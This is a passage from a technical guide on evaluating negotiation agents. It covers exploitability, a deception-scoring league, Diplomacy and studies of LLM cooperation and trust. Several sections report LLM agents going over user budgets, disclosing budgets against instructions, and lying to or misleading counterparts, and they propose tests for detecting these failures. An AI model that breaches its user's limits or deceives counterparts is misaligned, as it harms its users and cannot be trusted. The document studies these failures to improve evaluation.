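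Developers should fix the model version, prompt, tools and settings before the sealed test. Afterwards, the evaluator should compare the sealed-test ranking with the validation ranking. A big change suggests that some agents had overfitted to the validation set or that the two sets test different abilities. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) similarly compares public and hidden scores as one check on the ranking in a contest for industrial AI agents.

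Once developers have seen detailed results from the sealed test, its opponents are no longer unknown. The evaluator can add them to the development set for the next round, but has to write or find new ones for the next sealed test.

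## Testing whether an agent can be exploited or misled

The opponents in a sealed test are new to the agent, but nobody designed them to exploit it. Once people rely on an agent, others have a reason to look for its weaknesses, so an evaluator should also measure how much an opponent could gain by adapting to the agent and how easily one could mislead it.

### Calculating exploitability

In bargaining, the exploitability of a strategy s can be defined as

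exploitability(s) = the most any opponent can earn against s − what s earns against itself

The reference point is self-play because an opponent could always earn the self-play payoff by copying s. If the result is zero, no opponent can do better against s than by copying it, so two agents using s are in a Nash equilibrium.

The table applies this to the 2011 finalists, using the payoff matrix that Baarslag and colleagues published. The last column shows each agent's own payoff against its best opponent.

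| Agent | Self-play | Best opponent | Opponent's score | Exploitability | Agent's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gahboninho | 0.713 | Nice Tit-For-Tat | 0.716 | 0.003 | 0.728 |
| AgentK2 | 0.710 | Gahboninho | 0.744 | 0.034 | 0.633 |
| HardHeaded | 0.576 | TheNegotiator | 0.651 | 0.075 | 0.783 |
| BRAMAgent | 0.615 | IAMhaggler2011 | 0.710 | 0.095 | 0.850 |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.593 | IAMhaggler2011 | 0.714 | 0.121 | 0.733 |
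| TheNegotiator | 0.688 | Gahboninho | 0.824 | 0.136 | 0.656 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.776 | HardHeaded | 0.913 | 0.137 | 0.611 |
| Nice Tit-For-Tat | 0.634 | AgentK2 | 0.793 | 0.159 | 0.683 |

In bargaining, unlike poker, one side can gain without the other losing, so the exploitability formula can give a high figure when nobody was harmed. Nice Tit-For-Tat has the highest exploitability, yet it earned more against AgentK2 than against a copy of itself. HardHeaded's 0.075 has a similar explanation. Two HardHeaded agents did so badly together that TheNegotiator could easily improve on their result when paired with HardHeaded, and HardHeaded's own score rose by even more. Only IAMhaggler2011, AgentK2 and TheNegotiator earned less against the opponent that scored highest against them than they did in self-play. IAMhaggler2011 lost the most, 0.165.

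An agent can also have a low exploitability score and still do badly against a particular opponent. Gahboninho earned only 0.574 against HardHeaded, 0.139 less than in self-play. This loss doesn't count towards its exploitability because HardHeaded earned 0.706, slightly less than another Gahboninho would have earned in its place. Evaluators should therefore also report the agent's lowest score against any opponent.

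An agent can have low exploitability without cooperating. An agent that rejects every offer has an exploitability of zero, since no opponent can get anything from it. In the Nice or Die scenario, the best reply to Hardliner, which never concedes, is to give in and take 0.16, which leaves Hardliner with 1.00. Two Hardliners negotiating with each other get nothing, so Hardliner's exploitability is 0.16, about the same as Nice Tit-For-Tat's average over all eight scenarios.

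It makes sense to calculate exploitability separately for each role. Suppose an agent in the job negotiation accepts any deal that beats its reservation value, and two copies of it settle on €50,000 and one office day (0.70 for the candidate, 0.60 for the employer). When the agent plays the employer, a tougher candidate can get 0.85 by insisting on €55,000, so exploitability is 0.15. When the agent plays the candidate, exploitability is zero, because no deal that the candidate would accept gives the employer more than 0.60. An average of 0.075 would hide that the agent is exploitable only as the employer.

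### Building an opponent to exploit the agent

Exploitability measured against a fixed pool of opponents is only a lower bound, because a better exploiter may exist outside the pool. If the 2011 pool had contained only the top three finalists, Gahboninho's exploitability would have been zero. Without AgentK2 in the pool, Nice Tit-For-Tat's exploitability would have been 0.130 instead of 0.159.

The simple time-dependent strategies show how large the error can be. When two Boulware agents divide a surplus of 1, each holds out for most of the negotiation, and they agree on 0.50 each after 87% of the time has passed. Impatient opponents get less than half. But Boulware's demand falls to zero at the deadline, so an opponent that waits can get almost everything. Its exploitability in this game is therefore about 0.50, the same as Conceder Linear's, but testing it against a pool without a patient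 opponent would not reveal this.

A stronger test is to build an opponent specifically against the agent:

1. Freeze the agent, including its model version and prompt.
2. Search for a strategy that earns as much as possible against it. For a classical agent, the search can vary the settings of a simple strategy or use reinforcement learning. For an LLM agent, another LLM can read the transcripts and revise its own bargaining instructions over several rounds.
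3. Run the best strategy in fresh negotiations, because its score in the search is likely to be partly luck.
4. Run the same search against Conceder Linear as a check. If the search can't discover that waiting works, its failure to exploit the agent means little.

The result is still a lower bound, but a more informative one. Evaluators should publish the number of negotiations the search used, since an agent that avoids being exploited in 50 negotiations may still be exploited within 5,000.

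### Generosity and its risks

IAMhaggler2011 most clearly shows the tension between cooperation and safety. It had the highest joint utility in the 2011 final, but its readiness to concede also let HardHeaded take a utility of 0.913. An evaluator who rewards only joint utility will favour agents like this without noticing how much they can lose.

The eight finalists tested by Baarslag and colleagues also rewarded toughness, since all of them conceded more to Hardliner than to Conceder Linear. This can be sensible in a single negotiation, because a poor deal is better than none. Baarslag and colleagues compare the high-conflict Energy scenario to the Hawk–Dove game, in which it is best to yield to an aggressive player and to be aggressive toward a yielding one. But if an agent always yields to stubborn opponents, people will learn to use stubborn agents against it.

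There are several ways to limit this:

| Remedy | Effect on an exploiter | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Concede only in return for concessions | Holding out gains nothing | Two cautious agents can get stuck |
| Never go below a fixed utility | Limits how much it can take | The agent may reject the only fair deal |
| Refuse lopsided offers some of the time | Greedy demands stop paying on average | The agent loses some worthwhile deals |

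The most natural remedy for exploitation is to concede only when the opponent does. MiCRO, which measures concessions by counting new offers, is hard to exploit in balanced scenarios, while tit for tat can give up too much in return for a concession that loses the opponent little. Rejecting any deal below a fixed minimum is simpler but cruder, as ValueModelAgent's results in the Nice or Die scenario showed.

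The job negotiation shows how occasional refusal works. A candidate who could get 0.70 from the balanced deal demands €55,000 and one office day, which is worth 0.85 to the candidate and 0.30 to the employer. If the employer refuses and the talks fail, the employer loses only 0.05, while the candidate falls back on 0.40. Suppose the employer accepts such demands with probability p. The candidate can then expect

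0.85 × p + 0.40 × (1 − p)

This is less than 0.70 whenever p is below two thirds. An employer that accepts 60% of the time makes the demand unprofitable (0.67 compared with 0.70) and still closes most deals. The method only deters opponents who know about it or can learn it from experience, so refusing a stranger who will never return just loses the deal. The employer also needs a rough idea of the candidate's utilities.

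An evaluator can compare remedies by running each version of the agent in self-play and against an opponent built to exploit it. A good remedy lowers the exploiter's earnings without greatly reducing joint utility in self-play.

### The 2026 deception league

An opponent can also gain by misrepresenting its preferences to the agent. ANAC made this the task of its main league in 2026. *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), which sets out the rules, gives the example of Anna and Bart, who are dividing apples, bananas and cherries. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, while Bart likes bananas best and cherries least. If they bargain openly, Anna gets the cherries, Bart gets the bananas and they share the apples. But if Anna convinces Bart that she loves bananas too, she can present giving them up as a sacrifice and get all the apples in return.

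Two agents negotiate over several issues by alternating offers, with a known number of rounds. Each also estimates the other's utility function. Agent A's score is

(U of the deal − r) ÷ (highest possible U − r) + τ(A) ÷ (τ(A) + τ(B))

The first term is A's normalised advantage, its gain over its reservation value r as a share of the largest gain it could have made. The second is A's share of one extra point, where τ(A) is the accuracy of A's estimate of B and τ(B) is the accuracy of B's estimate of A. Accuracy comes from Kendall's rank correlation, d:

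τ = (1 + d) ÷ 2

If there are no ties, τ is the proportion of pairs of deals that the estimate puts in the right order. A perfect estimate scores 1, guessing scores about 0.5 and a reversed ranking scores 0.

Suppose the candidate in the job negotiation has an accuracy of 0.8 and the employer 0.4. The candidate gets 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or 0.67, of the extra point and the employer gets 0.33. If they agree on €50,000 and one office day, the totals are:

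| | Advantage | Share of extra point | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| Employer | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The deal is almost equally good for both, so nearly all of the difference comes from the extra point. The candidate also gets more from the extra point than from the deal, and would keep the 0.67 even if the negotiation failed.

The employer's accuracy may be low because the candidate misled it skilfully or because its opponent model is bad, and the formula treats both cases the same way. ANAC's *ANL 2026 League Tutorial* includes a minimal example agent that assumes its opponent's preferences are the exact opposite of its own. In the job negotiation, this assumption puts 29 of the 36 pairs of deals in the right order, an accuracy of 0.81, before anyone has made an offer. If both sides wanted the same things, the same assumption would score 0 without any deception.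 Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how opposed the parties' preferences are.

The formula rewards misleading an opponent more than hiding information. If A's estimate is perfect and B can only guess, A gets two thirds of the point. To get more, A has to make B's estimate worse than a guess.

If only one of the two agents has a working opponent model, that agent gets the whole extra point. This rule would heavily penalise MiCRO, which bargains well without an opponent model. If MiCRO assumed that its opponent's preferences were the exact opposite of its own, it would recover much of the loss without changing any of its offers.

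Evaluators can test separately how well an agent hides its preferences and how well it models its opponents. To measure concealment, they can feed the agent's recorded offers to several standard opponent models and compare the models' accuracy with that on a baseline agent's offers. If the models score 0.80 on offers from the Boulware baseline and 0.60 on the agent's, the agent hides its preferences better than Boulware does. To measure opponent modelling, they can check the agent's estimates against a fixed set of opponents that don't try to deceive it.

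### What the season's scores suggest

The league ended on August 20, 2026, when the organisers announced the winners in Bremen. The public leaderboard on ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) shows results from a tournament during the season, not the final standings. Its third-placed agent, Snake, isn't among the 32 agents the page lists for the official competition.

The season's results are still useful for judging the scoring rule. ANAC's *Tournament 19190 Results* covers 40 agents and 25,600 negotiations in eight scenarios. ChangAgent had the highest average at 5,154, followed by AgentNexus_2.0 with 5,092 and Snake with 5,020. These agents finished in the top three in all five season tournaments listed on the page, though not always in the same order.

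The highest score in a negotiation was 10,000, which probably represents the maximum of two points. The three lowest-ranked agents never scored above 5,000, which is consistent with their getting nothing from the extra point. If so, the extra point was worth 2,500 per agent on average, about 60% of the average score of roughly 4,100. This can change an agent's ranking substantially. An agent called Ianos rose from 38th place to 25th between two consecutive tournaments as its average increased by 2,455, about half the extra point, probably because its opponent model had failed in the earlier tournament.

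An agent that reached no deal and got half the extra point would also score 2,500. Many agents' lower quartiles were very close to that score, so perhaps a quarter or more of their negotiations failed. A league that measured only deals might have discouraged such failures more strongly.

Normalising the advantage caused a different problem, because a single bad deal could cancel out several average ones. Agent360 came 36th, although its median score was higher than the seventh-place agent's. Its worst negotiation scored −18,800. Large negative scores can occur when an agent accepts a deal below its reservation value in a scenario where it had little to gain. For example, with a reservation value of 0.80 and a best possible deal of 1.00, accepting a deal worth 0.10 gives an advantage of −3.5. Evaluators who use this formula should also report the median and the number of losing deals. They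 should publish the deal and deception scores separately too, as ANAC's testing tool does for single negotiations.

### How LLM agents lose their users' money

LLM agents can be exploited even by opponents that weren't designed to exploit them. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, all now old, as buyers and sellers of electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, in negotiations of up to 30 rounds.

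OpenAI's o3 was the strongest bargainer overall and GPT-3.5 the weakest. The choice of seller mattered more than the choice of buyer. Changing the buyer model altered the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller altered it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues estimated what a weak agent costs its user by comparing seven pairings of agents on 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. The reference pairing was two DeepSeek-R1 agents.

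| Weaker model | Change in price when it bought from DeepSeek-R1 | Change in price when it sold to DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.1% | −14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.2% | −7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +1.1% | −6.9% |

(The Qwen2.5-7B buyer's figure is calculated from the published average payments; the paper gives 2.09%.) These figures are changes in the total price. The sellers' profit would fall by a larger percentage, because they still had to pay the wholesale cost.

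Some agents also broke their users' limits. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. Bargaining well didn't guarantee staying within budget, since o3 overspent in 2.7% of cases, while GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate, 0.4%. GPT-4o judged from the buyer's messages whether there was a deal, so it may have recorded some breaches that didn't happen. A deployed agent should not rely on the model to stay within budget, since ordinary code can block any payment above it.

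A budget check can't stop a buyer from paying more than the retail price when its budget allows it, as several of the weaker buyers sometimes did. In the conversations that the researchers examined, this often happened after the seller asked about the budget early on and the buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary. The seller then aimed for that figure and the buyer accepted.

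Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the extremes. Part of this gap is expected, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it. A fairer test compares budgets at the retail price and 20% above it. Both budgets cover the retail price, so the extra money shouldn't raise the price the buyer pays. If it does, the agent is either revealing its budget or bargaining less hard because it has more to spend.

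Newer models have related weaknesses. For example, *TERMS-Bench* found that they bargain worse under pressure. Opponents can also use free text to attack the model itself instead of bargaining with it, so an evaluation should include security tests as well as difficult negotiators.

A simple test of how easily an agent is misled has a program make the same sequence of offers with different messages. The messages are neutral in some negotiations and contain false claims in others, such as a rival buyer who doesn't exist. The difference in the agent's average result measures how much believing the claims hurts it. A third version, in which the rival is real and the agent can verify it, would show whether the agent uses good evidence or has just learned to ignore everything the other side writes.

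### Concealing preferences and lying

A single deception score can confuse keeping a budget private, which protects the user, with inventing a rival offer, which is lying. Most people would want their agent to do only the first.

The deception league has no free text, so its agents can mislead only through their offers, which is risky. If Anna pretends to love bananas by asking for them, Bart may agree, and she will be stuck with the fruit she likes least. LLM agents can mislead with less risk in chat, because a false statement there isn't a binding offer. An evaluator therefore can't infer how honest they are from their offers alone.

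| Behaviour | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing | "I'd rather not discuss my budget." | How accurately standard models, or people, can infer the agent's preferences |
| Misleading through offers | Asking for something it doesn't want in order to trade it away later | How often it requests such terms, compared with a version told to bargain openly |
| Lying | "Another buyer has offered me 90" when nobody has | How often its factual claims contradict its private information |

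To measure lying, an evaluator needs facts it can check. For example, the agent might be told privately that it has no other offer, and a scripted opponent would ask at a fixed point in the negotiation whether it has one. Answering "no" is honest, refusing to answer is concealment, and answering "yes" is false. The test should include negotiations both with and without a rival offer, because an agent that always answers "yes" would look honest if it were tested only when it had one.

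An agent that gives its opponent a false answer about whether it has another offer may be mistaken rather than lying. To check, the evaluator can make a separate copy of the conversation and ask the agent there to tell its own user whether it has another offer. If it answers the user correctly, the false answer to the opponent was probably not a mistake. Repeating the test with prompts that permit bluffing, forbid it or don't mention it would show whether the agent lies by default or only when its user allows it.

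## Testing cooperation when agreements are not enforced

Agents in an ordinary ANAC session can't break a deal, and in most editions they kept no memory of earlier encounters. But when a purchasing agent orders from the same supplier every month, the supplier can deliver late and the agent can remember it.

### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose the employer and the candidate in the job negotiation sign a one-year contract for €50,000 and one office day, which gives the employer a utility of 0.60 and the candidate 0.70. After the candidate starts work, the employer demands three office days. This raises the employer's utility for the year to 0.80 and lowers the candidate's to 0.35.

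If the two will never meet again, breaking the promise earns the employer an extra 0.20. But suppose that after each year there is a probability p of another contract, and that a cheated candidate never works for this employer again. The employer then gets only its reservation value of 0.25 in later years. The two options are worth

keep: 0.60 ÷ (1 − p)

break: 0.80 + 0.25 × p ÷ (1 − p)

Keeping the promise is worth more than breaking it if p is above 36%, but that threshold depends on how the candidate responds to a broken promise. If the candidate forgives everything, breaking the promise is always worth more. An evaluator therefore needs to look at how an agent reacts to broken promises as well as whether it keeps its own.

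If both sides know that the third contract is the last, the employer has no reason to keep it. The candidate foresees this and won't sign, because signing would yield 0.35, less than the 0.40 from the other job offer. That makes the second contract the last one in practice, and the same argument applies to it. This reasoning, called backward induction, predicts that fully rational parties won't cooperate even in the first year.

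### Diplomacy: negotiating without binding promises

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight over Europe. Players negotiate, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A player can order a unit to support someone else's attack, and most attacks need such help. But the rules don't enforce promises, so an ally can promise support and then attack instead.

ANAC ran a Diplomacy league from 2017 to 2019. Teams wrote only the negotiating part of an agent and built it on D-Brane, an existing program that plays the game without negotiating. The 2019 contest, which Aydoğan and colleagues describe, had two rounds. In the first, four copies of an agent played against three non-negotiating D-Branes. In the second, the submitted agents played each other. To meet the challenge, an agent had to outperform D-Brane in the first round and beat every opponent in the second.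 No agent had outperformed D-Brane in 2017 or 2018, so the organisers made the 2019 task easier by giving the negotiators countries that are known to work well together.

| Agent | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 | Its proposals that others accepted in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Brane (no negotiation) | 15.15 | 5.56 | – |
| Saitama | 14.75 | 4.88 | 9,091 |
| Oslo A | 14.62 | 6.68 | 4,393 |
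| DipBrain | 14.56 | 5.06 | 4,373 |
| Biu3141 | 14.48 | too slow to take part | – |
| BackstabAgent | 14.47 | 4.20 | 6,585 |

All five negotiators did slightly worse than D-Brane in the first round. In the second round, only Oslo A did better than D-Brane, and it never accepted a proposal. Since no agent met the challenge, the prize went to Saitama under a backup rule for having the most accepted proposals, although it scored less than a program that never negotiates. The number of accepted proposals, like deal rate, does not measure what the deals are worth.

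The organisers concluded that many deals harmed the agents that made them. They also noticed that most agents made proposals only for the current turn. In Diplomacy, two players can rarely both benefit in the same turn, so one has to help now and expect the favour back later. Many agents also had bugs. The organisers decided that the task needed more time than a yearly competition allows, and discontinued the league.

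The scores don't show whether the agents could be trusted. Every entry relied on D-Brane for its moves, which probably left little room for strategic betrayal, and the published results include how many proposals were accepted but not how many promises were kept. The non-negotiating baseline is still well worth copying in LLM evaluations. Running the same model with its messages switched off would show whether negotiating improves its score.

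The Werewolf league tested a related skill, working out whom to believe. A few players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them and vote them out. Agents made claims and gave reasons in a formal language. The winner, Takeda, won 60% of its games and used machine learning to estimate which side each player was on. The organisers found that the best agents mostly waited and watched for suspicious statements, with very little back-and-forth. An agent could therefore win often by detecting werewolves well, without much skill at building a coalition.

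### Learning from past encounters

Breaking a promise has no lasting cost if the victim forgets it. Renting (2025), in *Learning in automated negotiation*, reviews the few main-league editions that let agents remember earlier sessions:

| Edition | What agents could use | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Data saved from earlier sessions | Opponents were anonymous |
| 2017 and 2018 | Earlier sessions with the same opponent and scenario | Only six sessions in a row |
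| 2021 | Data saved about named opponents, released between rounds | Only 2 of 8 entries learned from it |
| 2022 | Any saved data about named opponents | 11 of 19 entries learned from it |

The organisers blamed the poor 2021 result on their complicated rules for saving data. They had reused the same scenarios for every pair of agents, so they needed rules to stop agents from carrying knowledge of a scenario into the next session. In 2022 they generated a new scenario for every session and let agents save any data. Each pair met 50 times. The organisers then erased all saved data and repeated the tournament with the roles swapped.

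Some agents used their memory to become more accommodating, and others used it to put pressure on opponents. DreamTeam109Agent accepted a wider range of offers from an opponent if earlier sessions had gone badly. Tjaronchery10Agent refused to concede in its first three sessions with an opponent, and softened after that only if refusing had not worked. Deals were still binding, so agents could learn from past sessions how stubborn an opponent was, but not whether it would keep an agreement it was free to break.

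To measure the benefit of learning, Renting reran the tournament with saved data erased after every session. The top four agents in the normal tournament all learned between sessions, and one of them, DreamTeam109Agent, fell from third place to 17th without its memory. But ChargingBoul and SuperAgent, which came first and fourth with learning, came first and second without it, so memory doesn't explain their success. SmartAgent rose from last place to eighth when its memory was erased.

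For this comparison, Renting erased every agent's memory at once, so an agent's change in rank reflects both the loss of its own memory and the loss of its opponents'. Erasing one agent's memory at a time would separate the two effects.

An agent's score can change even if the agent never learns, because its opponents adapt to it. When Renting extended the tournament from 50 to 1,000 meetings per pair, the scores changed most in the first 400 and the ranking kept shifting slightly after that. AgentFO2, which did learn, got steadily worse. A score after 50 meetings therefore reflects only one stage in a changing population, so evaluators should publish scores over time as well as the overall average.

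MiCRO, which has no memory, came tenth in Renting's rerun. But two MiCRO agents negotiating with each other earned 0.820 each, and neither could gain by switching to any of the other 18 strategies. This was also true of SuperAgent, at 0.767, but of no other agent. Renting suggests that learning is especially useful for exploiting weak opponents, and that its advantage may disappear when only strong ones remain.

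The order of meetings also matters if an agent carries lessons from one opponent to the next. Order probably made little difference in 2022, because the agents kept separate records for each opponent. But an LLM with a single running memory might, for example, distrust a new opponent because the previous one cheated. An evaluator should therefore run the meetings in several random orders, starting each run with an empty memory.

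### CoopEval: which rules sustain cooperation?

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested LLMs in social dilemmas, games in which everyone does better if all cooperate but individuals have an incentive not to. They used four:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other 0.
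- In the Public Goods game, three players get 1.5 each if all contribute and 1 each if none does. A single free-rider gets 2.
- In the Trust Game, one player can invest and the other can share the returns, which gives them 10 each. If the second player keeps everything, the investor gets 0 and the other 20.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower price, plus $2 for the player who named it and minus $2 for the other.

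The researchers combined these games with different rules, which they call mechanisms. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. All are now old. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points. The researchers ran nearly every possible match-up three times, which produced over 50,000 decisions. (When partners changed every round, they drew them at random.)

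In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happens in a simulation where users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Mechanism | How it works | Average score | After users switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The game is played once | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again with 80% probability after each round and see the last three rounds | 0.587 | 0.992 |
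| Reputation | Partners change every round, and players see their new partner's recent actions | 0.321 | – |
| Extended reputation | Players also see how their partner's past partners had behaved | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | Players can let a mediator with a public plan choose for them | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | Players can agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 0.801 | 0.999 |

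Mediation and contracts worked best, but both reintroduce enforcement. For example, a mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. A contract could make a player who defects against a cooperator pay the cooperator 2. A player would then earn 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player did. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts, but once a contract was in force, a player who defected could not avoid paying.

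Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, extended reputation, mediation and contracts can all sustain full cooperation between rational players. Of these, only repetition and reputation test cooperation without enforcement. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation can be in a player's interest when the chance of another round is at least 50%. The experiment used 80%, so the incentive was strong enough. However, all four mechanisms can also sustain universal defection, so agents still have to arrive at cooperation themselves.

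With reputation, the models often failed to cooperate. In the first round, before anyone had a history, all models except the two Gemini versions defected 50% to 100% of the time in the Public Goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma. Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. Surprisingly, they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Extra information about a partner's past partners made the results worse. The random order of encounters also adds noise to each model's score, which the researchers consider unavoidable under this mechanism.

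The near-perfect scores after users switch models are encouraging, but they depend on which six models were available. The simulation increases the share of each model that earns more than average, which can drive out models that undermine cooperation.

Two other features limit what CoopEval can show about an agent's trustworthiness. The prompt asks for as many points as possible, so defecting is the right answer in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma and is little evidence of how the same model would treat a partner under ordinary instructions. The players also choose actions without first making promises, so the results measure whether they return favours, not whether they keep their word.

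### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, studied trust in richer negotiations. Five parties negotiate over five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible deals. They take turns proposing deals for up to 15 rounds, and the first deal to get four votes passes. The proposer automatically votes for its own deal. One party secretly wants no agreement and raises plausible objections to hide this.

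The same parties play 20 games in a row with different preferences each time. In one setting, the honest parties are two hard bargainers, which hold out for more than their reservation values, and two agreement-oriented agents. In the other, they are one hard bargainer and three agreement-oriented agents. Every game has 7 to 10 deals that all four honest parties prefer to no deal, and they can pass any of these without the saboteur if they all agree.

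After each game, every agent updates a trust score from 0 to 1 for each of the others, starting at 0.5. Agents can't see transcripts of earlier games, so these scores are all they carry forward. The researchers compared three ways of producing them:

- In the beta reputation system, the LLM counts positive and negative observations about each party, and a program calculates trust as (positive + 1) ÷ (positive + negative + 2), with older evidence counting for less. Three positive observations and one negative would give 0.67.
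- With a rubric, the LLM scores five kinds of behaviour, such as how often a party cast a deciding vote against a deal.
- In the free-form method, the LLM chooses its own criteria.

Some agents received only the scores, while others also received instructions on how to use them when proposing and voting. The researchers ran 10 sequences of 20 games for each condition and focused on two models that are now old, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both with reasoning.

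The agents identified the saboteur quickly. By the fifth game in the setting with two hard bargainers, they trusted it less than any honest party in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments. The table shows how often the parties reached agreement with the free-form method.

| Honest parties | Model | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hard bargainers, two others | Gemini | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
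| Two hard bargainers, two others | Grok | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| One hard bargainer, three others | Gemini | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% |
| One hard bargainer, three others | Grok | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% |

Scores alone produced no statistically significant improvement with any of the three methods. With instructions, Grok's agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points. In those cases, the extra deals benefited the honest parties, whose gains over their reservation values rose by 43% to 45%.

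Instructions could have helped by producing better trust scores or by making agents use them better. To find out which, the researchers took the scores that Grok agents had formed without instructions and gave them to Grok agents that had instructions. In the setting with one hard bargainer and the beta system, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0%. Sarker and colleagues define the trust–agreement gap as the difference between the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its trust scores and the rate it actually reaches. The 30.5-point rise is a lower bound on this gap because nobody can try every possible instruction.

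The instructions did not reliably raise agreement when the scores carried no real information because the researchers had either fixed them all at 0.5 or drawn them at random.

In the setting with two hard bargainers, about 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations with trust scores included an honest proposal that all four honest parties should have accepted, but one hard bargainer voted against it along with the saboteur. For Grok, the figure was up to 48%. The hard bargainer usually identified the saboteur correctly, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote would decide the outcome.

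Part of this gap comes from the prompt, which told hard bargainers to hold out. The two models were also not typical of the six in the study. The other four either already reached agreement over 94% of the time or often accepted deals below their reservation values, so trust had little room to improve their results. Even Gemini showed no clear gap, though that may only be because these particular instructions didn't suit it.

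A high detection rate can also hide unfair suspicion of honest parties. With the rubric, only 27% to 30% of Gemini's votes on proposals from distrusted parties concerned the saboteur, and most of the others concerned honest hard bargainers. Evaluators should therefore report how often an agent distrusts honest partners. As in CoopEval, the test did not involve broken promises, because a deal that passed was final.

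### What to add to a bargaining test

Evaluators still need much of the bargaining toolkit when agreements aren't binding, including scenarios with known utilities, simple baselines, tests in both roles, self-play and a varied pool of opponents. But they should calculate payoffs from what the parties did, not what they agreed to do. In the example at the start of this section, the agreement would have produced a joint utility of 1.30, but the parties' actions produced 1.15. Reporting both figures shows that breaking the agreement reduced joint utility by 0.15.

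The baselines should include an agent that always keeps its promises, one that always breaks them when this pays, and one that plays tit for tat by copying its partner's last action. Four additional measurements would cover most of what ordinary bargaining tests miss:

| Measurement | Test | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of kept promises | Let the agent break promises at a profit | It may promise very little, or be unable to deliver |
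| Response to betrayal | Have a scripted partner break one promise and then behave well | It may not have noticed the betrayal |
| Recovery after error | Make a partner's delivery fail by accident | It may reasonably suspect a lie |
| Behaviour in the last round | Announce the end in some runs and hide it in others | It may not have understood that nothing follows |

If the rules include a formal action for making a promise, as some benchmarks do for making an offer, a program can measure the rate of kept promises without a judge model. The rate should count only promises that the agent could profit from breaking, because keeping the others is not evidence that it honors agreements. Varying the gain from breaking a promise also helps, because an agent that gives up 0.05 to keep its word may not give up 0.40. The program should also record whether the agent was able to deliver, since a country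 in TradeWar that promises more than it can produce may have miscalculated rather than cheated.

To test how an agent responds to betrayal, an evaluator could script a partner that keeps its promises for five rounds, breaks one in the sixth and keeps them again from then on. The evaluator records whether the agent retaliates and how many rounds pass before it cooperates again. An agent that never reacts is easy to exploit, and one that never cooperates again loses the benefits of working with a partner that has gone back to keeping its promises.

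Evaluators should test recovery from errors separately because a strategy that handles betrayal well can handle accidents badly. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and one defects by mistake. The other defects in the next round, the first then retaliates, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each averages 1.5 points per round instead of 2. An evaluator can create such accidents at random and tell both agents the cause in half of the runs. A good agent should forgive more readily when it knows that the defection was an accident.

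The last-round test helps distinguish prudence from a commitment to honesty. CoopEval ended its repeated games at random, which is a sensible way to sustain cooperation but doesn't separate these two motives. If an agent keeps 95% of its promises when it doesn't know which round is the last, but only 40% in a last round it knows about, most of its reliability depends on expecting to meet the partner again. If the rate stays at 95%, the agent may value keeping its word, or it may not have noticed that it could gain by breaking it. Asking a separate copy of the agent to calculate the payoff from each option would help distinguish these explanations.

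## Testing with people and with simulated people

An agent that does well against programs may do badly with people. In the Nice or Die scenario, an agent can demand the deal worth 1.00 to itself, which leaves the other side 0.16. Without a deal, both sides get nothing, so a program that only maximises its own utility will eventually accept the 0.16, but a person may well refuse it.

### Why people are different opponents

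Lin and Kraus point out in *Automated Negotiations* that most research on negotiating agents assumed a rational opponent. But people don't reliably maximise their expected utility or follow equilibrium strategies. They also dislike unequal outcomes, and they repay both kindness and unkindness.

Whether people know they are dealing with a program also matters. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can only accept or reject the split. If they reject it, both get nothing. Lin and Kraus cite an experiment by Sanfey and colleagues in which people rejected unfair offers from other people significantly more often than unfair offers from a computer. An agent that participants see as "the computer" may therefore succeed with greedier demands than one they believe speaks for a real seller. Evaluators should tell participants the same thing users will be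 told after deployment, and report what they told them.

People also react to free-text messages, which Boulware agents ignore. Warm prompts helped LLM agents in the MIT-led tournament, but every opponent there was an LLM, so the result may not carry over to people.

### Diplomat, QOAgent and KBAgent

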